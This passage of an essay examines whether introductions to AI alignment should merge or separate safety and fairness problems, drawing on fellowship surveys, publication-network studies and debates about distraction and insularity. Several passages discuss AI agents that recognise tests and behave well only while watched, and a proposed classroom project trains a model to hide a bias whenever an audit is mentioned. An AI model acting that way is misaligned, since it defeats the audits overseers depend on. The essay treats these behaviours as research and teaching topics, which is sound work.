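The surveys of MATS alumni have a similar gap. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes responded to a survey (a 46% response rate), and 78% of them were doing alignment research. One said that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and wasn't sure whether the change was for the better. This describes the influence of a fellowship rather than an introduction to the field. In a 2025 survey about how MATS had helped alumni, the most common answers were research skills (32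 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). The published answers don't include a new view of which problems matter.

Individual histories are more informative, though there are few of them. According to a Coefficient Giving summary, someone handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, and he trained in machine learning to work on AI safety. In early 2023, at MATS, he concluded that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo Research to build them. The book seems to have helped recruit him, but he didn't settle on his problem until eight years later.

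### How to isolate a steering effect

A decisive study would give similar people different definitions of alignment, keep everything else the same, and see what they work on later. A large online course could do this as follows:

1. Before the course, participants write down which problem they would work on if they had to start today. They also list their skills, their funding and any introductions they have already read or taken.
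2. The organisers assign discussion groups at random to one of two versions. Both include the same readings on fairness, interpretability and agentic risk. One presents them as parts of a single problem, and the other presents agentic risk as a separate problem called alignment. Teachers, projects, guest speakers and job contacts stay the same.
3. At the end, participants say which of several cases, such as a biased hiring model, are failures of alignment. This shows whether they adopted the definition.
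4. Two or three years later, researchers who don't know which version each person took find out what they work on. They ask people in interpretability what they are using it to find.
5. The researchers compare everyone they assigned to each version, including those who dropped out or never entered the field.

Both versions need to include the fairness readings. Otherwise, people who took the merged course might choose fairness only because they had heard more about it, and the study would measure the effect of the readings.

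The last step keeps selection from biasing the comparison. If the separated version bored people who cared about biased lending and they quit, a comparison of graduates working in AI would find fewer of them working on fairness, and it would look as if the course had changed people's minds. Counting everyone would show that those people had left, and the plans people wrote down at the start would show who had switched problems.

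The study would need to be large because most participants won't end up in the field. If 10% of people who took the merged version later worked on fairness, compared with 5% of people who took the separated one, researchers would need about 430 people in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, since members of a discussion group influence one another. BlueDot's 2022 course would have been too small, but BlueDot's courses together have reached thousands of people.

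The results could also distinguish between two reasons the framing might not affect what newcomers work on. If the groups finished with the same definition, they hadn't absorbed the framing. If they finished with different definitions but chose the same problems, something else, such as jobs or mentors, decided what they worked on. Adding a third group that had to wait a few years for the course would make it possible to measure recruitment too, though few course organisers would want to turn people away for that long.

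A smaller study could test the influence of mentors with records that MATS already has. Many of the 2026 applicants applied to both interpretability and control streams. Researchers could compare those who got an interpretability place with those who got a control place, including only people who preferred interpretability and whom mentors in both areas rated close to the cut-off. If most of those placed in control were still working on it three years later, the placement would have moved them away from their first choice. MATS made only 126 offers in summer 2026, so finding enough such people would take several rounds. MATS would also have to fix its question about courses to learn which introductions they had taken.

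## What publication data show about the divide between safety and ethics research

Publication records cover far more people than any fellowship's files, and they show finished work rather than plans. If introductions lead some newcomers to work on agentic risk and others on fairness, safety and ethics researchers should write about different problems and with different co-authors. Roytburg and Miller found roughly this pattern in 6,442 papers. But researchers can split into separate groups for many reasons, and some of the measured gap comes from how the papers and authors were labelled.

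### What citations, co-authors and topics measure

Citation analysis tracks which papers cite which others. It can show that two groups read each other's work, but people also cite papers to criticise them or because everyone else does. Co-authorship analysis measures collaboration, so it misses influence between people who have never written a paper together. Topic analysis compares what papers are about, but papers can share a vocabulary and have different aims. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) notes that citation and co-authorship analysis show well how a field is organised but reveal little about its content. Two people studying why models refuse loans, one at a civil rights group and one at an AI company, might match on topic but share no co-authors and cite none of the same papers.

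Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In a co-authorship network, it is the share of co-author pairs who belong to the same group. Suppose A, B and C work on safety, and D, E and F on ethics. A, B and C have each written with the other two, D has written with E, E with F, and C with D. Five of the six pairs are within a group, so homophily is 83%. Among pairs that include a safety researcher, it is three out of four (75%), and among those that include an ethics researcher, it is two out of three (67%).

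The 83% figure is high, because each link would have a 40% chance of joining two people with the same label if someone shuffled the six labels at random.

Distance is another way to measure separation. A and F are four steps apart, through C, D and E. Four of the nine possible safety–ethics pairs are within two steps of each other. C and D are bridges because every route between the groups runs through them.

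### The divide Roytburg and Miller found

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in AI's ethics or security. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The search returned 11,831 papers, many of them unrelated, so they used a language model to select the ones about safety or ethics, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications and agreed with 91% and 94% of them.

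A paper counted as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. Authors got labels in the same way, based on all their papers together. The network contains the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

Homophily in this network was 83.1%. It was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, similar to the proportions in the six-person example. The table compares the main results with those Roytburg and Miller found after shuffling the labels. They don't give a shuffled figure for homophily, but it should be about 50% for two groups of similar size.

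| Measure | Observed | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Links within a group (homophily) | 83.1% | About 50% (estimate) |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Bridging paths that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Bridging paths that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

A bridging path is the shortest route between a safety author and an ethics author. The top authors are those with the most co-authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the two communities are deeply insular and that contact between them depends on a few people. They blame separate conferences, funding and university departments for the divide.

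### Testing the result

The figures for bridging paths are the weakest evidence of a divide. With shuffled labels, the top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the paths, because prolific authors are central to the network whatever they work on. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1% fell to zero. They take this as a sign of fragility, but the share also falls to zero with shuffled labels. Contact between safety and ethics depends on a few people, but so would contact between any two groups of authors picked from this network.

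The distances are also hard to interpret. Within five steps, 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs and 23.6% of safety–safety pairs. Ethics researchers are therefore further from one another than from safety researchers, which suggests that the ethics community is scattered as well as separate. Within seven steps, cross-group pairs are only one percentage point less likely to be connected than the average for same-group pairs, a difference that could easily be chance.

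The 21.5% baseline also looks too high. Shuffling labels should give the average for all pairs, which is about 18.5% based on the three figures above if the groups are similar in size. The baseline probably includes mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more connections. Leaving them out would shrink the shortfall from nearly five points to under two.

Homophily of 83.1% is better evidence because it is far above chance. But Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which doesn't fit their own labels. A pure-safety author and a pure-ethics author can't share a paper in this collection, because that paper would need to have only safety keywords and only ethics keywords. In a network of only pure authors, homophily would be 100% by definition. The published percentages fit a network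 with just two groups and some links between them, so the calculation seems to have assigned each mixed author to one of the two groups.

Labelling authors by their papers also raises homophily, because co-authors share some of the papers that determine their labels. Suppose every author has three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and authors belong to the group that has most of their papers. Even though no author prefers either field, two who share one paper would land in the same group 62.5% of the time, and two who share two papers would do so 75% of the time.

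Shuffling the papers' labels and then relabelling the authors would correct for this effect, whereas shuffling the authors' labels doesn't. Anyone could run that test, since Roytburg and Miller released their code and data with the 2026 conference version. I would be surprised if the effect explained the whole gap between 50% and 83%, but it could explain a good part.

### Authors who work on both sides, and authors with one paper

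Of the 4,564 regular contributors in the network, 51% are mixed, meaning they have published work with keywords from both safety and ethics. If every author had exactly two papers, drawn at random from the collection, about 59% would be mixed, and the share would be higher with more papers per author. Authors therefore stay on one side more than chance would predict.

Some of that crossing may come from the keywords used to label papers. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing", "validation" and "honesty", so a fairness paper could be labelled mixed because it mentions validating a model. The overlap could mean that many researchers work on both kinds of problem, or that the labels are too noisy to show who does.

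The safety list also includes "interpretability" and "explainability". A researcher who helps rejected borrowers understand a lender's decision could therefore count as doing safety research.

The keywords came partly from introductions. For safety, Roytburg and Miller cite Hendrycks's textbook, a survey of language-model safety and a TED talk by Yoshua Bengio. For ethics, they used surveys of fairness and responsible AI, among other works. If an introduction leaves bias out of safety, the safety keywords taken from it will omit bias too, and papers chosen with those keywords will seem to show that safety researchers ignore bias. Two graduate researchers, one from each field, reviewed the lists, which guards against odd choices but not against definitions that both fields take for granted.

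*What holds AI safety together*, a co-authorship study by two doctoral students in social science, depends on introductions even more directly. The students hand-picked 200 papers to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, and checked their choices against CHAI's recommended materials, Barak's Harvard syllabus and the references in Hendrycks's textbook. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. This is weak evidence about how united the whole field is, because the students chose papers that the field's teachers already group together.

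For a study of newcomers, the biggest gap in Roytburg and Miller's network is that it excludes the 16,126 authors with only one paper in the collection, 78% of the total. Roytburg and Miller left them out because the network would otherwise be too sparse to analyse, and they acknowledge that their conclusions may not apply to newcomers. Subtracting the network's authors from the full totals shows that 52% of those left out were labelled pure safety, 39% pure ethics and 9% mixed. The mixed share is low mostly because someone with one paper can be mixed only if that paper is.

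Some of these people are established researchers, not newcomers, who wrote one relevant paper and went back to their usual subject. Many newcomers are also missing because the collection excludes preprints and blog posts. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together* raised a similar problem with its 200 papers, noting that MATS fellows and mentors alone had contributed to about 185.

### How the choice of papers creates differences

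Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what safety and ethics papers are about. Their 1,770 ethics papers are the proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from some individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and Yudkowsky's institute. One of the two read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk. The table gives some of the results.

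| Mostly in ethics papers | In both | Mostly in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| No way to challenge an automated decision | Models that nobody can interpret | Tampering with an agent's rewards |
| Management of workers by algorithm | Unreliable benchmarks | AI systems that collude |
| Data collection without consent | Weak governance | AI systems that improve themselves |
| Unequal effects on the environment | Malicious use | Written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer |

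The categories in the middle column can hide different aims. For example, the two communities want interpretability for different reasons. Their remedies also differ, since ethics researchers often involve the people a system will affect and safety researchers almost never do. Both communities work on learning what people value and prefer.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the abstracts using software that turns each one into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. By this measure the two sets of papers have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. The researchers suggest that the fields may be converging, but warn that AI writing tools may instead be making everyone's prose more alike.

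Other explanations are possible. Researchers in both fields now write a lot about language models, so their abstracts would share more words even if their aims hadn't changed. The sources of the safety papers also changed, because the earlier review stopped in November 2023 and every later safety paper comes from the chosen organisations and individuals.

Choosing papers by conference and laboratory guarantees some of the differences in the table. FAccT, for example, has fairness in its name, so its papers can be expected to discuss it. A study of biased hiring software would count as ethics if it appeared there, but would be in neither the ethics set nor the safety set if it were presented at a general machine-learning conference. Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest that this happens often. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the papers in their dataset, so at least 1,610 of the 2,959 pure-ethics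 papers, or 54%, appeared elsewhere. The researchers who wrote those papers share conferences with safety researchers, so leaving them out makes the fields look further apart.

The earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), shows how much the choice of papers matters. It searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The largest group of the resulting 383 papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than preventing existential catastrophe.

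That may well be true, but a search for "robust" is bound to find papers on coping with noise. The review also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the work on catastrophe appears. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added the laboratories' papers for the larger study, the most common risk changed from noise to badly specified systems. The search terms included neither "fair" nor "bias", so the review can't show how much fairness research belongs to safety.

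### What citations show

Citations would be a more direct way to look for the influence of introductions, because a paper's reference list may name an introductory book. The closest study is Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), from a research centre at Georgetown University. It uses a map of science that groups papers by citation links, whatever their authors call their field.

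Toner and Acharya found eight clusters of papers, 15,197 in all, on robustness, interpretability and learning what people want. The most-cited works in these clusters are technical. In robustness, they are two papers on how changes to an image too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel it, for example by mistaking a school bus for an ostrich. In interpretability, the most-cited work is a 2014 paper on seeing what happens inside image-recognition systems.

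A ninth cluster, with 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, is very different. Three of its four most-cited works are books for a broad audience: Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the only paper among the four, ranks second, behind Kurzweil's book.

So popular books are clearly visible in the citations of general writing about AI risk, but they are not among the top references in technical research. They could still have influenced the technical researchers. Marius Hobbhahn trained in machine learning because of *Superintelligence*, but researchers have little reason to cite the book in a paper that tests a model for deception. Citations can also exaggerate a book's influence. Toner and Acharya suspect that many people cite *Mind Children* only for its remark that things people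 find easy, such as walking, are hard for machines.

The clusters don't show whether safety and ethics researchers read each other, because Toner and Acharya didn't look for fairness research. They took their three areas from overviews of AI safety, including a post by DeepMind and a list of example topics from Open Philanthropy. They report that the European Union came a close second to the United States in interpretability, and suggest that one reason is European privacy law, which may give people a right to an explanation. If so, researchers with quite different motives are citing the same papers.

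Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field* maps citations within ethics, so it doesn't show how often safety and ethics papers cite each other. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the average safety article has 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI as a whole, but these averages don't show who cites the articles.

No published study appears to have counted how often newcomers' first papers cite introductory texts or agenda papers, but the data for such a count exist. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together* put the number of works citing *Concrete Problems* at about 5,000. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) studies who moves into AI using the records of 3.7 million computer scientists with at least two papers, which shows that researchers can follow individual careers on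 a large scale.

Someone could use similar records to find each author's first paper on safety or ethics, check which introductions it cites, and see what the author worked on before and afterwards. *What holds AI safety together* considered citation analysis but decided against it, partly because it is often unclear what a citation means. That would be a serious problem here, because a newcomer's supervisor may have written the reference list, and few people cite a podcast or a course. If a first paper cites *Concrete Problems* and studies reward hacking, the agenda may have steered its author, or the author may have already chosen reward hacking and just needed something to cite in the opening paragraph.

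## Whether introductions should merge the problems or separate them

Nobody has measured how much a framing influences what newcomers work on, but anyone writing an introduction still has to choose one. The choice depends partly on technical questions, such as whether a method that detects bias would also detect deception, and partly on how the two research communities treat each other.

### The case for merging

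The argument for a merged framing has three premises:

1. Biased classifiers and runaway agents fail for the same reason, which is that they learn something other than what people meant to teach them.
2. Methods that help with one failure therefore tend to help with the other.
3. People who see the failures as one problem will cooperate more and prevent more harm.

The first premise is true of many failures. Some come from the stand-in objectives in Christian's book, and another common cause is that conditions change after training. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found work on this in both fields, with safety researchers mostly studying how performance drops and ethics researchers studying how a fair system becomes unfair.

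The best objection is that a capable agent can change its behaviour when people are checking it. Suppose an auditor gives a hiring model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the model treated one pair in every 1,000 unequally, the auditor would have about a 5% chance of seeing no unequal treatment in 3,000 pairs, so a clean result would be fairly reassuring. But this assumes that the model behaves the same way in the audit as it does at work. The assumption is reasonable for a program that only scores CVs, but an agent that recognises tests could pass three million tests and misbehave afterwards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that a pass may itself be evidence of deception.

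Someone who favours merging could reply that a company might also tune its hiring model to pass an audit. In that case, though, a person is doing the deceiving, and a court can question them. The auditor can also insist on testing the version employers use.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Ethics and safety researchers both use tools that show which parts of an input affected a decision, and both try to break chatbots with hostile prompts. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two fields' methods and found that ethics researchers had not taken up the monitoring of models' written reasoning, and that safety researchers lacked methods for reducing bias. Some of this gap may exist because the two communities work separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separate communities rediscover each other's ideas, and Transformer reports that language-processing researchers make this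 complaint about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability. A merged introduction might help spread methods that could already work in both fields.

The third premise is that a shared account could bring people who care mainly about jobs or discrimination into a political coalition. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a technical community focused on existential risk raised the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal.

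However, a broad label lets ordinary product work pass as safety. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, discusses watermarks that would let a teacher recognise an essay written by ChatGPT. Ahmed considers this a valuable fix but asks whether ordinary work on a company's product needs a story about saving the future. If "safety" covers every improvement that prevents some harm, a company could report a large safety budget without doing anything about its most dangerous systems.

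A narrow label doesn't prevent this either. Transformer describes companies that warn of catastrophe, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology first. It would be more useful to make companies state which harm a project is meant to prevent and how anyone could tell whether it worked.

Merging could also make some people less willing to cooperate. Ahmed cites the researcher Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes the causes that effective altruism shows the public, such as animal welfare, from more contested ideas at its core, such as AI killing everyone. A fairness researcher who is wary of this difference might see a merged introduction as bait, particularly since Christian called his chapters on bias an "on-ramp".

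### The case for separating

The argument for a separated framing also has three premises:

1. Losing control of AI could permanently harm everyone, whereas biased software harms fewer people and leaves others able to correct it.
2. Preventing loss of control takes different methods and stronger evidence.
3. Few people work on it, so each extra researcher makes more difference.

The usual objection to the first premise is that a harm's likelihood and what anyone can do about it matter as well as its size. Ahmed told Overthink that prominent safety figures should have to say what we stand to lose if they are wrong, and suggested money, time and careers. That is a fair question, but critics should have to answer it too, because if they are wrong the loss could be permanent. The risk has also been harder to dismiss as speculation since the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although that attack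 was very far from causing extinction.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise a different challenge by asking whether bias and loss of control could be points on a single continuum of lost human agency. Jenna Burrell makes a related point in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast discussion with several critics of the AI industry. She is more troubled by automated decisions taking away people's self-determination than by their unfairness, and she points to European data protection law, which lets people object to some automated decisions and have a human review them. On this view, a borrower's right to appeal and an engineer's ability to switch off an AI agent protect much the same kind of human agency.

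The comparison is useful for teaching, but a court can overrule the lender, and perhaps nobody could overrule a sufficiently capable agent. Even if the harms differ only in degree, remedies that work on the lender may fail on such an agent.

Navaie's paper supports the second premise. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers need to show that it will never do certain things, even when someone provokes it. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time would be excellent in most fields, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Navaie compares this with commercial aviation, where engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, though nobody has the data to set such a target for AI.

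But alignment researchers don't seem to meet this higher standard. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Only one person coded the papers, and Navaie didn't compare them with other AI research, so the pilot can't show that alignment research is worse. Still, finding no such check in ten papers would be surprising if more than 28% of alignment papers had one. If claims about agentic risk need unusually strong evidence, outsiders need to check the research more, and a separate field makes that less likely.

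The third premise, neglect, was more convincing a few years ago. Ahmed says that 80,000 Hours once presented AI safety as neglected while everyone worked on ethics, and that the position has since reversed. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she complains that work based on the prospect of artificial general intelligence gets far more funding than work on everyday harms. Roytburg and Miller's collection has nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, but many of the safety papers have little to do with agentic risk.

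Whether the work is neglected also depends on what it is compared with. According to Transformer, the computing needed to train one leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving has granted more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024, which might not have paid for one such model. Work on agentic risk can therefore be well funded compared with fairness research and still get little money compared with making AI more capable.

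### The distraction argument

Critics of separation also say that attention to catastrophe takes resources from work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Distraction Argument and traces it to sources including a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad argues that technology companies use talk of existential risk to look concerned about safety, which reduces the pressure on them to fix the harms they already cause.

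Policymakers' time is the clearest example of a limited resource. Ahmed told Hendrix that when policymakers bring in people to discuss speculative risks, they have less time for problems with solutions they could test now. Another guest, Jacob Metcalf, said that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked what other views might have been heard instead.

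AlgorithmWatch, which works on the present effects of automated systems, takes a more moderate position in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It treats long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus. Someone can accept this objection and still think that AI might one day escape human control.

The main reply to the distraction claim is that concern about AI isn't a fixed quantity. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that headlines about extinction make readers care less about bias, and Gilardi said in a University of Zurich announcement that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes these experiments to show that the distraction claim is simply false. That overstates the evidence, because the experiments measured opinions rather than budgets or laws.

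President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, came in October 2023, after months of public warnings about extinction. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as AI-made weapons. One policy could therefore address both kinds of problem, though Ahmed thinks the weapons measures took energy from more practical regulation. We can't tell from the order what the government would have done without the warnings.

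The trade-off is much sharper for an individual newcomer. Fairness research loses a researcher when a book about extinction persuades a student to drop a project on biased lending, but not when the book recruits someone from outside the field. The distraction argument is therefore a stronger objection to introductions that draw people away from such projects than to those that bring new people into the field.

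### The charge of insularity

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, makes the fullest case that AI safety is an insular community. Ahmed told Hendrix that the work began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding AI safety through his FTX Future Fund. She wanted to know what would happen when a close-knit community suddenly had much more money. FTX collapsed that November, but the community kept growing.

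An abstract published by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives their main claim. People interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have formed a single community that sustains itself through shared ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues examined these practices:

- **Forums:** People post research and build on one another's work before anyone outside has reviewed it. On the forum LessWrong, moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and users vote on posts, according to *From paperclips to bombs*.
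- **Career advice:** Sites such as 80,000 Hours explain which problems matter and list jobs working on them.
- **Forecasting:** Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive turn a speculative event into a date that people can plan around.
- **Research papers:** Researchers turn the community's concerns into technical problems that people outside it can also work on.
- **Prize competitions:** Sponsors choose a question and pay for good answers, which attracts outsiders and encourages them to start from the sponsor's premises.

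Introductions contribute to this process. Ahmed told Overthink that people would read the blogs and then a small canon of books: *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and works by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. A newcomer could encounter much the same assumptions from their first book to their first job.

A study of this kind can show that the practices exist and how they might reinforce one another, but not how many people changed their beliefs because of them. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more insular than AI ethics.

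The critics show signs of similar habits. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes researchers who felt alienated in computer science, looked for like-minded people, and found a welcoming reading group at Stanford, where they discussed a paper on the "eugenic ideologies underlying modern AI". Ahmed and colleagues' own study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose contributors also reviewed one another's papers. The editors told Hendrix that work criticising power in the AI industry had struggled to find a home elsewhere. Safety researchers also say they have their own forums because the established venues don't suit them.

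Rejecting an idea because a close-knit community spreads it would also be a mistake. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds the fear of machines dominating people in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, decades before effective altruism existed. The community did not invent the idea, though it may have made people more confident in it than the evidence justified.

The more recent debate is about how insularity affects research quality. Transformer reports that people must earn the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, and that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. It also cites a paper comparing research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The paper treats scheming as a serious concern but warns that a small group of researchers who already expect rogue AI may over-interpret ambiguous behaviour, as some ape researchers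 did.

Safety researchers answer that they need to move quickly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also working poorly, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT write their reviews. Another researcher said that working with people he already knows is much easier than vetting strangers.

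Speed is a good reason to publish before review, but a poor reason to skip independent checks afterwards. Another team could repeat an experiment after it appeared online without delaying anyone. The case for insularity is weakest for these later checks, and Navaie's pilot found none. An introduction could help a little by assigning a serious outside critic's work alongside the community's own canon, as BlueDot does for interpretability.

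### Keeping the problems distinct and teaching the connections

A third option is to present the problems separately but explain how they are connected. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the safety and ethics communities can deal with their differences. Their scheme describes researchers, but the table also applies it to introductions.

| Mode of engagement | What an introduction would do | Main risk |
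|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | Newcomers meet hostility instead of arguments |
| Disengagement | Avoid the disagreement | Caricatures survive, such as the idea that AI ethics is only about fair algorithms |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Give each field a chapter without connecting them | Nobody studies problems that fall between the fields |
| Critical bridging | Teach shared problems and explain the remaining disagreements | Compromise weakens both positions |

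Confrontation can expose whose evidence counts and which problems funders take seriously. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit they may underestimate the value of confrontation where compromise would only help companies look responsible. But they worry that careless attacks confuse and alienate newcomers, who may leave before learning what the disagreement is about.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, particularly of problems rather than communities or worldviews. For example, safety and ethics researchers could agree on what counts as a reliable benchmark and design one together, even if they disagree about the far future. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers and found enough overlap to make this plausible, but that doesn't show that bridging works better than the other modes. They also leave out funding, lobbying and social differences between the two communities, which they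 say may be the main causes of the worst hostility.

Some conflicts will remain. For example, releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) lets outsiders examine it for bias but also makes its safeguards easier to remove. A good introduction would explain why researchers who agree on those facts might still disagree about whether to release the weights.

### One lesson written three ways

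A lesson on the sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool, can illustrate the difference between the framings. A language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, and the autoencoder re-describes that list as a few active "features". Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as "woman" or "this is a test". A student can turn a feature down and see whether the model's answer changes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers use autoencoders to study bias, while safety researchers use them to discover what concepts a model has learned.

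A merged lesson might continue like this:

> AI systems go wrong when they learn something we didn't mean to teach them. A hiring model may learn to prefer men, and a coding agent may learn to satisfy its tests instead of fixing the bug. We often can't tell from the output what a system has learned, so we look for the feature responsible and weaken it.

The first project would try this on a small hiring model and a small coding model, and compare how much of each fault disappears. The student would learn a technique that applies to both, but might conclude that it works just as well on an agent trying to hide something.

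A separated lesson would begin with that possibility:

> A capable AI system may recognise that we are testing it and behave well until we stop. Its answers are then weak evidence of what it would do unobserved. We look for features that respond to signs of a test, turn those features down, and see whether the system still behaves well.

A student could take a model that researchers had trained to misbehave only outside tests, and try to make it misbehave during one. This would teach the student the right caution about agents, but give them no reason to think about job applicants.

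The third version would teach the connection and where it ends:

The same tool can answer different questions. With a hiring model, we ask which facts about applicants affect their scores, so we can correct the model and give people a useful explanation. With a capable agent, we also ask whether it would act differently if nobody were watching. The agent might have learned to hide this, so finding nothing suspicious is weaker evidence that it is safe.

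For a first project, the student could train one small model to favour men when it ranks CVs, and a second to do the same except when its instructions mention an audit. The student would then run a mock audit and search both models for the preference. If the search found it only in the first, the method would have failed to transfer, as people who favour separation expect. If the search found it in both, that would be weak evidence for merging, because a model trained to follow a simple rule is very different from an agent that devises its own deception.

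The connected lesson is the best choice for a general introduction, because it takes only a few more sentences and doesn't require the reader to accept a disputed claim about how similar the problems are. Separating the problems makes more sense in a short course that trains people for particular jobs, as long as students are told what the course leaves out.

The connected project is also more demanding. The student has to train two models, and a beginner with ten hours might finish just the first and learn only about bias. The teacher needs to know both literatures. A student who wanted to continue the work might have trouble finding a supervisor, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list joint doctoral programmes among the arrangements that still need to be tried.
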